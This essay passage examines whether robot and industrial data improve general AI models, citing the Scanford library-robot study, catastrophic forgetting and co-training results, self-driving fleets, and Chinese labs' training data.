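*Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (Grannen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes the most direct experiment on this question. A robot called Scanford, an arm on a wheeled base, spent two weeks checking shelves in a library's East Asian collection. Five librarians would need about nine months to go through the whole collection. Scanford photographed each shelf, and a vision-language model (a language model that also takes in pictures) identified the books. The model was the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL.

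The researchers used the library's catalogue to label the photographs without human help:

1. The robot's location showed which range of call numbers should be on the shelf.
2. The model received the catalogue entries for that range along with the photograph, and listed the titles and call numbers it could see.
3. Software compared the list with the catalogue, checking both the wording and the order of neighbouring books.
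4. Photographs whose lists matched well enough went into the training set, and the software discarded the rest.

This kept 5,019 of 8,232 photographs, or 61 percent. The catalogue alone was not enough to label the photographs, because some books were on loan or in storage. Fine-tuning took at most seven hours on one Nvidia H200 chip.

| Test | Before | After | Google's Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the library's books | 32.4% | 71.8% | 43.7% |
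| Reading difficult English text in other pictures | 24.8% | 46.6% | 30.7% |
| Reading difficult Chinese text in other pictures | 30.8% | 38.0% | 3.4% |

The book test had only 71 photographs, so the model went from about 23 right to 51. The lower two rows matter more here because they show that work in one building improved a skill that is useful elsewhere. Those tests use public collections of blurred, partly hidden or oddly printed text, and the model improved on them although it had trained only on bookshelves. The robot was also doing a real job while it collected the data. Librarians estimated that it saved them 18.7 hours, and staff had to step in 26 times, for less than five minutes each time.

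But reading difficult text is similar to reading worn book spines. Grannen and colleagues did not test whether the model got better or worse at mathematics, code or general knowledge. They also did not fine-tune a second copy on the same number of pictures of text from another source, so the benefit may have come from any extra training on pictures of text, rather than the robot's data specifically.

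Nearly all the improvement, on both the books and the other text, came from the first 1,352 photographs, which took about an hour and a half to collect. Almost four times as much data added little. The model might have learned something new from data collected by a robot in a hospital or a supermarket, but it did not from photographs of more shelves in the same library. This fits poorly with the idea that an advantage compounds as data accumulates.

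Few workplaces have a record like a library catalogue to check labels against. A warehouse can use its stock records, but a factory has no list of the scratches its cameras are supposed to find.

### What robot data does to a general model

Most models that control robots begin as vision-language models, so researchers can test the same model before and after it learns to act. It usually gets worse at everything else, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on robot recordings and then asked it whether particular objects were in a picture. Its score on this test, called POPE, fell from 88.87 percent to 0.04 percent.

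POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing would get about half of them right. A score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have recognised some of the objects. Either way, it could not be used as a general model. *LangForce* (2026) describes a similar failure in a robot-trained model that could no longer hold a coherent conversation, even in plain text.

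The standard remedy is co-training, in which developers mix general questions about pictures into the robot data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) gives the clearest before-and-after figures, for a model that started as Qwen3-VL-4B:

| Test | Original model | Robot data only | Robot and general data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERQA (reasoning about physical scenes) | 40.0 | 0.0 | 40.8 |
| POPE (objects in pictures) | 89.7 | 0.0 | 88.5 |
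| MMMU (university-level questions with images) | 51.7 | 0.0 | 46.2 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 92.7 | 0.0 | 79.4 |
| ChartQA (reading charts) | 76.8 | 0.0 | 59.2 |

The mixture preserved most of the original model's ability, but scores still fell on nine of the ten tests Xiaomi ran. The score rose only on ERQA, by about three questions out of 400. Xiaomi suspects that this gain came from questions and captions written about the robot's pictures, rather than from the record of its movements. The finished model may score lower than these results suggest, because Xiaomi tested it before adapting it to a particular robot, and that last stage uses only robot recordings.

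Co-training worked much less well for Yu and colleagues, who mixed the two kinds of data equally and still saw general ability collapse. Xiaomi used only one general example for every six from robots, so the proportion alone cannot explain the difference. The quality of the general data and the choice of which parts of the model to train probably matter too. Xiaomi built a collection of more than 80 million examples and froze the vision-language part of the model halfway through training.

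Two studies from mid-2026 are more encouraging. *Embodied-R1.5* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason about physical tasks. The model lost little on seven general vision tests and improved on MMMU and ScienceQA. But the researchers did this training before they attached the component that moves a robot, so the study provides little evidence about the value of recorded movements.

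*Towards Predictive, Aligned, and Scalable Robot Learning* (2026) comes closer to isolating them. It compares two versions of a model called Lumo-2, one trained only on pictures and language and the other on robot actions as well. The two scored about the same overall, but the version trained on actions did better on some tests of visual perception, spatial understanding and planning from first-person video. So robot data can help a general model a little with skills close to a robot's work, provided developers preserve the model's other skills. None of these results shows an improvement in writing software or proving theorems.

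Developers' design choices support the same conclusion. In *Qwen-VLA* (2026), general pictures and text make up 3.4 percent of the training tokens and are included to limit forgetting. *DM0* (2026) describes a model that is designed for robots but learns general abilities before it learns to act. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) tries to restore lost ability by merging a robot model's parameters with those of a general model. Yu and colleagues run two copies of the same model side by side. One learns to control the robot and draws on the knowledge of the other, which is frozen and so learns nothing from the robot. This raised the success rate of one of their models in a simulated test from 52.5 to 58.4 percent.

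*What Transfers in Robot Learning* (He and Xu, 2026) surveys 232 works and sorts them into five kinds of knowledge transfer: simulation to reality, one task to another, one robot body to another, human to robot, and web to robot. All five aim to improve robots, and none covers transfer from robots to general models. He and Xu also graded the main claim in 185 of the papers. Only 15 both isolated what had been transferred and reported how much the results varied, and they found no independent replications. This is a reason to be cautious about small gains such as Xiaomi's on ERQA.

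A lab could settle whether industrial data helps general models by training two models with the same compute, replacing part of one model's usual data with industrial records, and comparing them on code, mathematics and unfamiliar tasks. No lab is known to have published such an experiment.

### Why factory records are a poor substitute for text

China could certainly produce enough industrial data to fill a training set. Suppose 10,000 production lines each photograph 10,000 parts a day, and each picture takes 1,000 tokens:

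10,000 × 10,000 × 1,000 × 365 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹³ tokens a year

That is about 37 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 36 trillion Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. But nearly all of them would come from pictures of the same parts under the same lights, and a model would learn almost everything in those pictures from a tiny fraction of them.

He and Xu use a result from learning theory to explain why success on one kind of data may not carry over to another. For yes-or-no predictions,

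error on the new task ≤ error on the old task + D/2 + λ

where D measures how much the two kinds of data differ, and λ is the lowest combined error that any single model could achieve on both. More pictures of parts can bring the first term close to zero. They do nothing about D, which is enormous if the new task is debugging a program. He and Xu offer the formula as a guide to what might go wrong, since robots and language models do much more than answer yes or no.

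Better sources of physical knowledge may exist outside factories. The *PhysBrain 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) argues that robot recordings cover too little of the world, and uses first-person videos of people handling objects instead. Software describes the objects in each clip, their positions and what the person does, then turns the description into questions and answers. American labs can get such videos as easily as Chinese labs can. GPT-5 and Gemini help produce the descriptions, so distillation may account for part of any improvement in the trained model.

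American companies can also collect physical data in bulk. The largest training set in Luong's own comparison of China and the United States belongs to Nvidia, whose Cosmos video model used 9,000 trillion tokens, 250 times as many as Qwen3-Max. That ratio overstates the difference, because video tokens carry much less information than words.

### What the leading Chinese labs say they train on

Technical reports describe training data only in broad categories. DeepSeek reported that it raised the share of mathematics and programming in V3's data and added more languages. Moonshot divided Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion tokens into web text, code, mathematics and knowledge. For Qwen3, Alibaba listed code, science, reasoning problems, books, text in many languages and synthetic data. None of the three companies listed factory, warehouse or robot records as a category.

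A broader category could include a small amount of industrial data, and these descriptions date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models such as Kimi K3 also learn from images, so their training data could more easily include industrial ones. A lab with valuable data that its rivals lacked would have reason either to advertise it or to keep it secret, so not mentioning it is only mild evidence against the claim.

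There is better evidence that recent progress came from practice in post-training. R1 learned to reason by attempting problems whose answers software could check, such as maths questions with known answers and programs with tests. V4.1 Flash and K3.1 Pro also improved through more practice. This kind of training needs a reliable way to mark each attempt and a great deal of compute. A computer can run thousands of attempts at once, but each attempt by a robot takes as long as the physical task does.

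### The test from self-driving cars

Cars have collected deployment data on public roads for much longer than humanoids have worked in factories. By the end of 2025, Tesla's customers had driven billions of miles while supervising its driving software, and Waymo's cars had driven somewhat more than 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Yet Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Tesla's taxi service started in Austin in 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. In China, Baidu began charging for driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing in 2022, also with far fewer cars than Tesla had on the road.

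The company with the most miles was therefore not the first to remove the driver. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, because Waymo and Baidu use laser sensors and detailed maps of limited areas, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras and wants its cars to drive almost anywhere. The companies also don't report their training compute in a comparable way, so outsiders can't work out how many chips a billion miles of data could replace. More data does improve driving, as the study that went up to 500,000 hours found, but the kind of data and the rest of the system also matter.

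One useful test is whether knowledge has moved from industrial models into general ones or the other way. In 2024, Waymo researchers built an experimental driving model, EMMA, on top of Gemini to use what Gemini already knew. They measured how well EMMA handled driving tasks, but not whether learning to drive made Gemini better at anything else. In China, Baidu runs one of the largest driverless taxi services, but Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai came closer than Baidu to the frontier in general models without running car fleets or factories.

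### An advantage in industry alone

Physical data could still help China lead in manufacturing and logistics without narrowing the gap in general models, as Luong acknowledges. Beijing wants AI to spread quickly through the economy. Its AI+ Initiative aims for AI agents, applications and devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, though it is unclear how anyone would measure that.

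The labs are still pursuing the frontier and have not found a replacement for chips. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, told employees in July 2026 that the company was still pursuing AGI. Rhodium Group notes that China's leading developers keep citing access to compute as a core constraint on competing with American labs. They would have less reason to do so if data from Chinese factories could make up for having less compute.

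An industrial lead would depend on more than data. Rhodium Group thinks China's strengths will pay off only if its companies can sell abroad, and that trusted-network rules in rich countries could leave them with more capacity than they can use. MERICS finds that Chinese robotics teams still lack their own general-purpose models and look to American research for breakthroughs. It adds that Chinese carmakers started behind Tesla and caught up through cheap production, state support and steady technical improvement, and that robot makers could do the same.

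General models may still limit how far that goes. Yu and colleagues' robot was more successful when they kept a frozen model beside its controller, so better general models could also mean better robots. Chinese manufacturers can build on Qwen or Kimi, which are downloadable and only months behind the frontier. That is more than enough for inspecting parts, but a robot expected to handle unfamiliar work would be held back by that gap.
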